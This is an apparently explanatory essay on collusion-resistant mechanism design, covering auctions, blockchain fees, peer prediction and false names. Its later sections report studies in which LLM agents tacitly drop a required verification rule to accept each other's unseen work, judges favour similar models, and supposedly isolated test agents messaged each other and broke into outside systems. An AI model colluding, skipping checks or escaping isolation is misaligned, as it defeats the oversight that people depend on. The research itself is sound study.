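Σ *u*ᵢ(*b*_C, *b*_−C) ≤ Σ *u*ᵢ(*v*_C, *b*_−C) + ε

for every coalition of at most *t* members, where each sum runs over the coalition. With ε = 0 this is *t*-truthfulness. This is the kind of bound that Sun and colleagues call for. It is useful only if ε is small. In a second-price auction with values up to 10, two bidders who both value the object at 10 gain nothing if they are honest and 10 if one of them bids zero, so ε would have to be at least 10.

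### A price that no report can change

The simplest mechanism that withstands side payments is a posted price, which the seller fixes in advance and each buyer accepts or refuses. Suppose a seller can copy a product at no cost and offers it to everyone at 6. Buyers who value it at 10 and 8 accept and gain 4 and 2, while a buyer who values it at 5 refuses. A buyer who acts on a false value can only refuse a good purchase or accept a bad one, and this changes nothing for the other buyers. A coalition's total gain is therefore highest when each member does what is best for itself. This assumes that buyers can't copy the product. If they could, the two who value it above 6 would buy one copy between them and save 6.

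The seller earns 12. If it had known the buyers' values, it could have charged 8 and earned 16, the most any single price would bring. In *Competitive Auctions*, Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues judge such sales against the best single price.

The loss can be much larger if the seller knows little about demand. Goldberg and Hartline prove this with an example in which all buyers share the same value, which lies between 1 and *h* and exceeds any amount *v* with probability 1/*v*. A seller that posts a price *p* sells with probability 1/*p*, so it earns 1 per buyer on average, whatever the price. A seller that knew the value would earn 1 + ln *h* per buyer on average. With *h* = 100, that is about 5.6 times as much.

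A seller that knows the range of values loses less. With three buyers whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the best posted price is 5, which earns 7.5 on average, while the best price in hindsight would earn about 11.4. With many such buyers, the percentage gap between the two figures is small.

A posted price is collusion-proof within one sale, but a series of posted prices may not be. If the seller cuts next week's price whenever sales are low, patient buyers can agree to buy nothing this week. The seller therefore has to set the price using knowledge from a source other than the current buyers.

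Posted prices also lose some of their protection when supply is limited. Kudva, Dowling and Aswani (2025), in *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information*, show how colluders then overbid. Suppose a seller offers one object at a price of 6 and draws lots among the buyers who accept. One honest buyer accepts, and two others, with values of 8 and 5, collude. If the buyer with value 5 refuses, the pair has one chance in two of getting the object. If it accepts, the pair has two chances in three, and it can pass the object to its partner if it wins. The honest buyer's chance falls from a half to a third.

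The seller's revenue is safe, however, because colluders still pay the posted price and have no reason to buy when none of them values the object that highly. In the earlier example of one object and ten bidders, the best posted price earns 7.15 on average, while a second-price auction with honest bidders earns 8.18. The posted price therefore costs the seller about 13% if everyone is honest, and earns more than the auction only when a large ring colludes, such as eight of the ten bidders.

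### Why protection against pairs leads back to posted prices

Schummer proved that a mechanism that adjusts its prices to demand usually cannot withstand small coalitions, even if the only threat is one participant bribing another to lie.

Schummer's argument concerns the points at which a participant's report changes the outcome. Suppose the outcome changes when a participant reports more than 6. A participant whose true value is almost exactly 6 hardly cares which outcome occurs. If somebody else would gain 1 from the change, that person could offer a small bribe to misreport, and both would benefit. To prevent this, the mechanism must leave everyone else equally well off on both sides of the change. When there are finitely many outcomes and participants' preferences can vary continuously, it follows that nobody's report can affect anyone else's gain. Schummer shows that this result holds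 even if only a fraction of the money reaches the person bribed.

A mechanism can still respond to reports if it compensates everyone affected. In one of Schummer's examples, a worker's noisy air conditioner costs a colleague in the next office 1. The worker may turn it on but must then pay the colleague exactly 1, which acts as a posted price for making noise. Because the payment exactly offsets theノise, the colleague doesn't care what the worker decides and has no reason to offer a bribe. But if the range of possible preferences is rich enough, a bribe-proof mechanism has to choose the same outcome whatever people report. Mizukami (2003) reaches the same conclusion under weaker conditions in *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions*.

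Goldberg and Hartline give a similar proof for buyers who each either get what they want or don't. Let *x*(*b*) be a buyer's chance of getting the product if it reports *b*. In a truthful mechanism, a buyer with true value *v* who reports a slightly higher *w* loses on average at most

(*w* − *v*) × (*x*(*w*) − *x*(*v*)).

Now suppose a partner would benefit if the buyer's report rose from 5 to 9. We can divide this range into 1,000 steps of 0.004. A buyer whose true value is at the bottom of a step loses at most 0.004 times the change in *x* by reporting the top. The partner can't gain more than this from the step, because otherwise the two could jointly profit from the lie. The changes in *x* add up to at most 1, so the partner gains at most 0.004 over the whole range. Smaller steps bring this bound as close to zero as we like, so the partner can't gain at all. The same reasoning applies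 to lower reports.

One buyer's report therefore can't affect another buyer's chance of buying or the price that buyer pays, so the mechanism is a posted price. Posted prices withstand coalitions of every size, so a mechanism of this kind that is safe against pairs is *t*-truthful for every *t*. Assuming that only small coalitions will form doesn't give a designer any more mechanisms to choose from.

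There are exceptions when participants can have only a few possible values. In *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains*, Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer (2018) study a buyer that needs the cheapest route through a network whose links belong to different firms. Suppose using a link costs its owner either 2 or 4. The buyer pays 3 to each firm on the chosen route, plus a fixed sum to every firm so that none loses by taking part. Being chosen therefore leaves a low-cost firm 1 better off and a high-cost firm 1 worse off. A firm that lies to change the route loses 1, and no single partner can gain more than 1, so the pair cannot come out ahead. Three firms can sometimes profit together, as the three people choosing a temperature did. Mihalák and colleagues prove that for this problem no mechanism withstands coalitions of three or more, and that none withstands even bribes between two firms once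 a third cost is possible.

### Weaker protection at a lower price

Goldberg and Hartline get around their impossibility result by using randomness so that a coalition usually has nothing to gain. Suppose 1,000 buyers would pay a certain price, and ten of them consider hiding this, which would reduce the seller's count to 990. The seller draws a number *s* at random and estimates demand by rounding its count down to the nearest number in a list such as *s*, 2*s*, 4*s* and so on. The lie changes the estimate only if a number on the list falls between 990 and 1,000, which happens about 1.5% of the time with a suitable way of drawing *s*.

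This protection makes the seller's count less accurate, since the rounded count can be little more than half the true one. The method also works only if the coalition is small compared with the market. If 500 of the 1,000 buyers belonged to it, they could change the rounded count every time.

Another option is to give up truthfulness for individuals. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (Karaca, Sessa and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an operator that needs 800 megawatts of power. Two suppliers can provide 400 megawatts each, at costs of $100 and $400, and a third can provide all 800 for $600. Under the VCG rule, the first two win and receive $200 and $500 if they bid their true costs. If both bid zero, they receive $600 each.

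Karaca and colleagues propose payments under which no group of bidders can offer the operator a better deal. In this example, the first two suppliers can never receive more than $600 together, because the third would do the whole job for that amount. If they split the $100 above their costs equally, they receive $150 and $450. But if the first supplier claimed a cost of $150, it would receive $175, so honesty is no longer its best strategy. The payments also don't protect the operator from a coalition that includes the third supplier, which could raise the $600 limit by bidding higher. Auctions of spectrum licenses in the United Kingdom and Switzerland have used variants of this approach.

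### Fees on a blockchain

Blockchains are a practical test of these results, because wallet software often sets the bids. A blockchain records transactions in blocks of limited size, so users bid fees to have theirs included. Whoever assembles a block, usually called the miner, also runs the auction and can add false bids, leave out real ones and make private deals with users.

An ideal fee mechanism would make honesty best for each user, for the miner, and for a miner that colludes with users. Chung and Shi's *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) proves that no useful mechanism does this when blocks have limited space. Even if the miner can collude with only one user, a mechanism that makes honesty best for each user and for that pair can never include a transaction.

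The first of the proof's two steps shows that the miner's revenue must be zero. The miner is in the same position as the partner in Goldberg and Hartline's argument, so its revenue can't depend on any one user's bid. If we lower the bids to zero one at a time, the revenue never changes. But users who bid zero pay nothing, so the revenue must have been zero all along. *Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2023) describes how, as a result, the network destroys, or "burns", everything users pay in earlier designs that meet all three demands.

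The second step relies on block space being limited. Suppose a block has room for one transaction, the fee is 6, and two users value the place at 10 and 8. The miner earns nothing whichever transaction it includes. The user with value 8 can therefore pay the miner 1 to leave out the other user's transaction and present their own as the one that bid 10. *Transaction Fee Mining and Mechanism Design* (2023) uses a substitution of this kind to show that only the mechanism that includes no transactions is safe.

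Posted prices work if every block has room for all users willing to pay. The network sets a fee in advance and destroys what users pay. Users have no reason to lie, and the miner gains nothing from false bids or private deals. But because the miner receives no fees, the network has to pay it in some other way. In 2021 Ethereum adopted a rule of this type, which destroys a base fee set according to how full earlier blocks were. Users can add a tip for the operator that assembles the block. When a block is full, they compete through tips much as in a first-price auction, and the rule no longer protects against false bids and private deals.

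Other researchers have looked for ways around the impossibility. One approach keeps bids encrypted and has several parties compute the result jointly, so that the miner can't choose among the bids. *Maximizing Miner Revenue* reports that this makes useful mechanisms possible when block size is limited, but the miner's revenue remains zero. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, study a weaker definition of collusion between the miner and users. They still find that no useful deterministic mechanism is truthful for users, honest for the miner and safe against collusion. A randomized mechanism that meets these three conditions can guarantee at most 84.2% of the best possible total value. *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) constructs a mechanism that meets all three under the weaker definition, but users have to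 follow a bidding rule other than reporting their values.

### Coalitions whose members don't trust one another

Most of these impossibility results assume that colluders keep their promises and know enough about one another to find a profitable lie. Schummer calls this the planner's "worst-case scenario". In 1997, the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied a weaker coalition, whose members don't know one another's private information. The cartel's organizer therefore has to give them a reason to join and to report honestly to the organizer. This can use up some of the gains from collusion, and a seller can design its mechanism to exploit this.

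Distrust among bidders does little to protect a seller who keeps using a second-price auction. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price* shows that simple bribes can still lead to collusion in these auctions when bidders don't know one another's values.

Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim showed in 2006 that a redesigned mechanism can often earn the seller as much as it would without collusion. The main idea is to make the seller's profit independent of the colluders' reports. For example, suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 10. An honest second-price auction earns 3.33 on average. The seller could instead give the object to the bidder with the higher report and charge each bidder

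1.67 + (own report)²/20 − (other's report)²/20.

The two payments always add up to 3.33, so no joint misreport can reduce the seller's revenue. A bidder who expects the other to be honest does best on average by reporting its true value, and expects the same gain as in the second-price auction. But if both bidders value the object at 1, they together pay 3.33 for it. They take part only because neither knows that the other's value is also low.

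This scheme would not be fully proof against bidders that can verify each other's values before deciding to join. This is an inference from the example, not a result that Che and Kim report. If the sale goes ahead only when both join, they would stay away whenever neither valued the object at 3.33 or more, which happens one time in nine, and the seller's average revenue would fall to 2.96. If they could verify each other's values only after joining, the seller would lose nothing, because the total payment would already be fixed.

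Two bidders that can verify everything in advance act like a single buyer facing a posted price. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* (2008) similarly finds that a cartel that coordinates its members' behavior and minimizes their total payment behaves in a sense like one agent. If the seller expects the two bidders to collude, its best price for the pair is about 5.77, which earns 3.85 on average. A second-price auction with honest bidders and the best minimum price would earn 4.17. Verification may be easier for software agents than for people, since an owner could let a partner inspect the instructions that set its agent's spending limit.

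Gorelkina (2018), in *Collusion via Information Sharing and Optimal Auctions*, models a cartel that can agree on a contract if its members all know, and know that the others know, that honesty and participation are worthwhile under it. Such agreements would be easier to reach if members could prove their values to one another. Narrowing the definition of collusion may not give the designer much more freedom, though. Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, count a deal between a miner and users as a threat only if honesty and participation are in every member's interest. With a single bidder, the truthful mechanisms that resist such deals are still exactly the posted prices that aren't too high.

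### Asking coalitions to declare themselves

If a seller can't prevent coalitions, it can ask bidders to name their partners. Aryal and Gabrielli (2015), in *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?*, describe an auction that Jing Chen and Silvio Micali proposed in 2012, in which each bidder reports its value and the members of its coalition. The bidder with the highest value wins and pays the highest value reported outside its coalition. If three bidders report values of 10, 8 and 5, and the first two declare a coalition, the first bidder wins and pays 5.

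A coalition has no reason to lie about its values because its own bids no longer affect its price. Fines discourage false claims about membership. If one bidder names another as a partner and the other doesn't confirm it, nobody wins. The first bidder pays 2*t* (*t* here is a sum of money), of which the second receives *t* and the seller keeps the rest. Real partners who gave different answers would therefore together lose *t*. Chen and Micali proved that honesty is a dominant strategy for each coalition and that the object always goes to the bidder who values it most.

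This guarantee covers efficiency but not revenue. The seller receives 5, the same as if these two bidders had successfully colluded in secret. The mechanism also rewards bidders for forming coalitions, since two strangers with values of 10 and 8 could save 3 by declaring themselves partners. If every bidder joined one coalition, there would be no outside bid to set the price. The proof avoids this problem by taking the coalitions as given. It also assumes that members know one another's values and want to maximize their coalition's total gain.

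Aryal and Gabrielli estimated what a coalition-proof auction would have cost California for highway contracts between 2002 and 2008. In this auction, the lowest bidder wins and is paid the lowest bid from outside its coalition. Of 413 bidders, 15 failed tests for competitive bidding, and a narrower test left four suspects. If those four formed a single ring, the auction would have cost the state $34 million to $107 million more than competitive bidding, or 1.6% to 5% of its spending. Including the economic cost of the extra taxes raises this to between 2.08% and 6.5%.

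Aryal and Gabrielli argue that the right comparison is with the unknown losses from secret collusion, which might be larger. But their estimate depends on the ring being small. Even 15 suspects are less than 4% of the bidders, and agents that share a supplier could form a much larger ring. The state would also have to promise never to prosecute bidders for what they declared, though Aryal and Gabrielli point out that leniency programs already protect some cartel members who confess.

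### Pricing with a guess about who colludes

Kudva and colleagues try to improve on posted prices by using evidence about which bidders collude. Their mechanism sells identical objects to bidders who each want one. A trained classifier first labels each bidder as a likely colluder or not. The seller then sets a single price for everyone, using only the bids from bidders not labeled likely colluders. The seller offers the objects to those bidders first, then offers any left over to the suspected colluders.

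The seller must learn from honest bids without letting bidders influence their own price, so it reads the bids from lowest to highest. Once it has read a bid, it must set the price at least that high, so the bidder can't profit from having influenced the price. Suppose there is one object, the honest bids are 7, 5 and 3, and two suspected colluders value the object at 10 and 8. The seller reads 3 and 5 first. It can then stop and set a price of at least 5, which may let the honest bidder with value 7 win. Or it can read the third bid, set a price of at least 7 and sell to one of the suspects. It decides by comparing the expected results, which requires knowing how bidders' values are distributed.

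If the classifier labels every bidder correctly, honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone, including the coalition. Colluders mislabeled as honest can bid low to reduce the price. Honest bidders mislabeled as colluders have to wait for leftover objects, and real colluders in the same group can crowd them out by overbidding. The upper bound that Kudva and colleagues prove on the lost value grows with the number of honest bidders mislabeled as colluders, but not with the number of colluders the classifier misses. They conclude that a classifier should be conservative about labeling bidders as colluders.

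In simulations with 110 bidders and ten objects, they varied the share of colluders from 10% to 90%. At 90%, a VCG auction earned only 49% of its honest revenue with one distribution of values and 39% with another. With perfect labels, the new mechanism kept at least 93% and 80%. Kudva and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a coin toss and looked at the worst result for revenue, total value or honest bidders' share across all levels of collusion:

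| Mechanism | Worst result, evenly spread values | Worst result, exponential values |
|---|---|---|
| New mechanism with coin-toss labels | 80% | 57% |
| VCG auction | 49% | 39% |
| Ordinary posted price | 24% | 38% |

A coin toss contains no information about collusion, so much of this advantage must come from how the mechanism sets its price and divides bidders into two groups. That is encouraging for sellers, because existing tests for collusion are unreliable. But a coin toss would make about half of the honest bidders wait behind the others, and even a good classifier would put some honest bidders there without proof that they had done anything wrong.

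## What happens when the participants are copies of one model, or one party under many names?

Coalition-proof mechanisms guard against participants who coordinate their reports. Copies of one language model can submit matching reports without communicating or intending to match, because the same model tends to reach the same answer from the same information. This correlated behavior can hurt the group as easily as help it, whereas collusion raises the group's gain at others' expense. When Anthropic had copies of Claude play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the copies could talk to one another, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

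The two problems need different remedies. Closing a message channel can stop agents from making a deal, but copies that never used the channel will still act alike. Mixing in other models makes the group less uniform, but different models can still collude, as they did in most of Cahyono's mixed-pair runs. Correlation can also make collusion easier. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) shows theoretically that two sellers that delegate pricing to the same pre-trained model can end up colluding because they share its bias.

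Correlation among participants doesn't harm truthful bidding in a second-price auction, but it matters in mechanisms that count or compare reports, such as votes and peer-checking schemes.

### Eleven voters who are not eleven

Suppose eleven voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least six are right is

Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from 6 to 11,

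where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of eleven. This comes to about 92%, so the group is much more reliable than any member. The table shows how quickly that advantage disappears.

| How the eleven voters decide | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|
| All independently | 92% |
| Half the time independently, half the time with one shared judgment | 81% |
| Five always share one judgment, six decide independently | 73% |
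| All always share one judgment | 70% |
| Five always vote wrongly as a block, six decide independently | 12% |

A shared judgment is right 70% of the time, however many voters repeat it. In the second row, the group is therefore right 92% of the time in half of the cases and 70% of the time in the other half. Adding voters barely improves this result. A majority of 101 independent voters would almost never be wrong, but if the voters shared one judgment half the time, the majority would still be wrong in about 15% of cases.

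In the last row, five voters attack the group by always choosing the wrong answer. The group is then right only if all six of the others are right, which has a 0.7⁶, or about 12%, chance of happening. Each of the six would have to be right 89% of the time for the group to be right half the time. Five copies that share an honest judgment do far less harm, because they are usually right. A person who sees only the votes on one question can't tell a block of attackers from a block of copies that made the same mistake.

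### How alike models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They looked only at questions both models got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs agreed on about 60% of these questions, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed on 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

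Someone who checks one model by comparing its answers with another's will miss a mistake when both give the same wrong answer. On Helm, when both models are wrong, their answers differ about 40% of the time, compared with the 67% expected if mistakes were random.

Buying models from different companies reduces shared mistakes only slightly. Kim and colleagues found that, on Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public link between the two models.

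Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A tempting wrong answer attracts people as well as models, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will seem to share a mistake. Comparing the models' agreement with random choice can therefore overstate how much they depend on each other. But shared mistakes affect the vote in the same way whatever their cause.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

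similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge whether the answers of 39 others were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge still showed a correlation, between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model judged more of a small Qwen model's answers correct (71%) than a larger Llama model's (67%), although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the test (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

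Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and accurate employers would have rejected them too. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way can't count on a second employer to correct the first one's mistake.

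Copies of a single model can behave even more alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

Discussion doesn't reliably restore the variety that copies of one model lack. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, while facts known to only one agent each favored the better one. After discussion, the majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models, which is worse than chance. A single agent that had all the facts almost always chose correctly. The agents talked mostly about what everyone already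 knew, as human groups often do.

### Paying reporters who agree

Peer prediction is a way to reward honesty when nobody can check whether a report, such as a customer's rating of a plumber, is true. It pays each reporter according to how their report compares with other people's.

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give the example of Alice, who hires a plumber. A good plumber does good work 90% of the time and a bad one 15% of the time, and Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that hers is good. If he does good work for her, she becomes more confident in him and puts the chance that the next customer gets good work at 87%. If he does bad work, she puts that chance at only 39%.

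The scheme compares Alice's report with one other customer's. It pays $1.54 if both say "good", $2.62 if both say "bad", and nothing if they differ. Suppose the other customer is honest. After good work, Alice expects $1.34 from saying "good" and $0.34 from saying "bad". After bad work, she expects $0.60 from saying "good" and $1.60 from saying "bad". Honesty raises her expected payment by $1 in both cases, so honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium.

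The guarantee fails if the customers agree in advance always to say "bad". Each then earns $2.62 every time, the most the scheme pays, whereas honest reporters average about $1.40. The group needs no threats to enforce the agreement, because a member who truthfully reports good work matches nobody and earns nothing. Always saying "good" is also an equilibrium and pays $1.54, still more than the honest average. Copies of a model that rates everything favorably could therefore outearn honest reporters without planning to.

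Jurca and Faltings' remedy compares each report with at least three others and pays for near-agreement instead of full agreement. By their formulas, with four customers, a customer who reports "bad" earns about $12.36 if exactly one of the other three reports "good", and a customer who reports "good" earns about $6.29 if exactly two of the others do. If all four reports match, nobody earns anything. Honest customers earn about $1.82 on average under this scheme, so the protection raises the cost by roughly 30%.

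This defeats a group whose members all follow the same instruction, but not one that can assign its members different roles. If one member always says "good" and the other three always say "bad", the three earn $12.36 each and the fourth earns almost nothing. No member can gain by changing only their own report. The fourth member would probably refuse the role unless the others paid them, but a single party that controls all four names would accept it. Jurca and Faltings prove that if every reporter can join the group and members can take different roles, no payment scheme makes honesty the only equilibrium.

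A designer can do more if some reporters are sure to stay honest. Jurca and Faltings calculated the cost in 5,000 randomly generated problems with up to 25 reporters, and the result depends on whether the colluders are separate parties:

- For separate colluders who can't pay one another, the payments should make honesty best for each colluder whatever the other colluders report. This costs almost nothing extra while fewer than a third of the reporters collude, and the cost then rises exponentially. Once more than half collude, no payments can achieve it, because the colluders can choose reports that cancel out the honest ones.
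- For one party that controls many names, the payments should make honesty best for the party's total income. This is possible even if only one honest reporter remains, but the cost grows exponentially once the party controls more than half of the names.

In the plumber example, protection against a small group of colluders costs little. With four customers, two of whom may collude without side payments, an honest report costs about $1.25, compared with $1.15 under the cheapest scheme that ignores collusion. All these schemes assume that the designer knows how often good and bad plumbers do good work and roughly how many reporters might collude. If copies of one model supply most of the reports, more than half of the reporters may be colluding without the designer knowing it.

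### Agents that check each other's work

The work-checking game Cahyono used comes from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang (2026). In their version, two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode, both complete a task and then judge each other's work. As in Cahyono's version, they can't send the complete logs the rule requires, so they should reject each other's work every time.

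Shi and colleagues tested ten models. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that both agents accepted work without the log at least once in 93.6% of the runs. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, this happened in 66% of all episodes and became the norm in 79% of the runs.

The agents reached this point in different ways. Rzeczpospolita reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash agents openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90% of cases. With GPT-5.6 Luna, most commonly one agent accepted first and the other followed after seeing the reward. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually dropped the rule at about the same time without discussing it. A monitor that searched messages for an agreement would catch most of the Gemini pairs but miss most of the Claude pairs.

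The reward explains why all three routes end with agents accepting work they haven't seen. Each correct verdict earns 10 points, so accepting unseen work that is correct with probability *p* earns 10*p* points on average, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). In Luo and colleagues' runs, *p* was about 0.87, so accepting earned an average of 8.7 points, while following the rule and rejecting earned 1.3. The better the agents are at their tasks, the more they gain by skipping the check.

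A fine for accepting faulty work has to grow with the agents' ability. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one costs 1, with an extra fine of λ for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues show that accepting unseen work still pays unless

λ ≥ (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.87 the fine must be at least 11 times the ordinary reward, and at *p* = 0.99 it must be 196 times.

Each agent writes a short private reflection after every episode, and these notes show how the change happens. In the records that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 agents running Qwen3.6 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting such work accepted it in the next episode 64% of the time after a note that loosened the rule, compared with 11% after other notes.

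Both agents earn more at the expense of whoever relies on the check, but this isn't collusion in the strict sense because neither punishes the other. In Luo and colleagues' runs with an untrained Qwen3.6 model, 10.5% of all verdicts approved incorrect work. The rule in this game can be satisfied only by rejecting everything, so a sensible employee might loosen it too. The result is most worrying for workplaces where a required check is possible but tedious, a case the game doesn't test directly.

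Luo and colleagues tried to train the habit away by rewarding each verdict according to the evidence behind it. A correct verdict with the full log earned 1 point, and a wrong one lost 1. Without the log, rejecting earned 0 and accepting lost 1, even if the work turned out to be correct. They also rewarded agents for completing their own tasks, because training them only to check made them worse at those tasks.

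After 192 practice runs of six episodes each, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1% on ten task sequences that the model had not trained on. The agents still completed about 87% of their tasks. They continued to receive feedback from the game that their rejections were wrong, but they seldom acted on it. A trained agent paired with an untrained one also seldom accepted without the log, doing so in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 69% for its partner.

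The method requires a rule that a simple program can check, such as whether the complete log arrived. Luo and colleagues tested the method in only one environment, where the trained agents did not always insist on the log. When longer messages allowed the full log to be sent, the agents still accepted work without it in a third of their verdicts, by the researchers' strict test. In many of these cases, the log had arrived in a slightly different format or with a small part missing.

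### Test agents that were not isolated

Evaluators often run many agents separately and treat each one's behavior as an independent observation. This assumption failed in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents in an internal cybersecurity test broke into systems at Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

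A little dependence is enough to spoil a large sample. If the results of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then *n* results measure an average about as precisely as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,200 agents and a correlation of only 0.01, that is about 92. Nobody has published the actual correlation, and 0.01 is only an illustration. Copies of one model could easily exceed it without exchanging a single message.

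It is hard to tell how much of the agents' behavior came from contact with each other and how much from their similarity. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that some agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue, but also that agents were unlikely to find the shared messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The messages may have changed the agents' behavior or only given them a justification for it. To find out which, an evaluator would have to rerun the same agents with no way to contact each other.

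Anderson recommends monitoring agents with models from a different family. The error measurements support this, since judges favor models like themselves. The measurements also suggest that the benefit is limited, because capable models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes.

### One party under many names

A party with several names can act as a coalition without the usual difficulties. It doesn't have to build trust among members or learn their values, and it doesn't need side payments because all the money goes to the same owner.

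In the VCG auction, a party bidding under several names can win without paying. Suppose a bidder values a pair of objects at 10, and a rival values the pair at 8. Under one name, the bidder wins and pays 8. If it instead registers two names and bids 9 for one object under each, the two names win with a total of 18. VCG charges each name for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. The highest total value the others can get, according to their bids, is 9 with or without the first name, so the first name pays nothing. The same is true of the second.

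A bidder that bids honestly under one name can never lose money, but bidding under two names is risky if it doesn't know its rival's value. If the rival valued the pair at 16, the bidder would still win both objects, but it would pay 7 under each name, a total of 14 for objects it values at 10.

No auction for combinations of objects can be safe against false names and also always give the objects to those who value them most, according to earlier work that Mazorra Roig and Della Penna summarize. Under mild further conditions, an auction that is safe against false names can guarantee at most 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible total value when it sells *m* different objects. That limit is 67% for two objects and 20% for nine.

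Charging a fee for each name can discourage one party from registering many, but honest participants pay it too. In Mazorra Roig and Della Penna's example, a reward of 10 is split equally among the registered names. At a fee of 0.1 per name, someone who faces three other names does best by registering about 14, which earns about 6.8 after fees. A second name becomes unprofitable only when the fee exceeds 1.5, which would leave an honest participant with one name less than 1 of its 2.5 share.

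If participants can create extra names at no cost, the organizer can instead shrink the total reward as more names appear, which Mazorra Roig and Della Penna call "pie shrinking with crowding". A participant must never earn more by using two names than by using one, so each additional name must at least halve the payment per name. With four participants, the organizer can pay out at most 5 of an original reward of 10. With ten, it can pay out only about 0.2, even if all ten are honest.

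Designers of voting rules face a similar choice. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna cite a proof that when extra names are free, the only rules that withstand them and meet a few basic standards of fairness either let any single voter approve an option or let any single voter veto it. Under either rule, voters gain nothing by voting twice, but the majority doesn't decide. If each vote has a cost, the best rule that withstands false names in a choice between two options picks the majority's favorite with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

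False names can also damage cartels. In the bidding ring that Graham and Marshall described, the organizer pays every member a fixed sum before the auction, so a bidder who joins under five names collects five payments. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna prove that in a second-price auction where anyone can invent names, no ring can both withstand false names and always let the member with the highest valuation win.

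The more direct solution is to make participants prove that they are distinct. An official identity document or a biometric check links each name to one person, but somebody has to issue and verify the credential, and people can sell or lend theirs. Many blockchains instead give influence in proportion to computing power or money deposited. Splitting a deposit among a hundred names then gains no influence, but richer participants have more of it. Reputation systems give more weight to names with a long record of good behavior, though a patient attacker can build up several such records. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna note that none of these methods is foolproof.

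One person may legitimately own many software agents, so a credential for each agent would show only that the agents are separate programs. To enforce one vote per party, a system needs credentials that identify each agent's owner. Identifying owners still doesn't make the votes independent, because eleven verified owners who all rely on the same model may cast eleven votes that repeat one judgment.

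## Which rules keep coordination from forming?

An operator that doesn't want to replace its auction or marketplace with a coalition-proof one can change the conditions around it. Most of the available measures weaken one of the four things a human cartel needs: agreement on terms, monitoring, punishment and barriers to entry.

### Sellers that don't play along

A cartel has trouble holding a high price if some seller in the market never agreed to it. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) calculates how high prices can stay when there is such a seller. In its model, *N* sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make, the cheapest seller gets every customer, and the monopoly price is 1. All the sellers start with AI agents whose strategies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, possibly one in which everybody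 charges 1. One seller then replaces its agent with a no-regret strategy, which stands in for a person who mostly repeats what has worked, while the other agents keep their strategies.

According to the main theorem, if this seller had been earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to the order of (ln *N* + 1)/*N* or lower. This result holds over a long period and with small price steps.

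The argument is simplest for the least profitable seller. All the sellers together earn at most 1 per round, so this one earned at most *c* = 1/*N*. It can't earn noticeably more by switching, because the original strategies were in equilibrium. Having no regret, it also couldn't have earned more than *c* from any fixed price. A fixed price *p* earns *p* in every round in which all the rivals charge more than *p*, so this can happen in at most a share *c*/*p* of the rounds. Adding up these limits over all prices from 0 to 1 gives an average market price of at most

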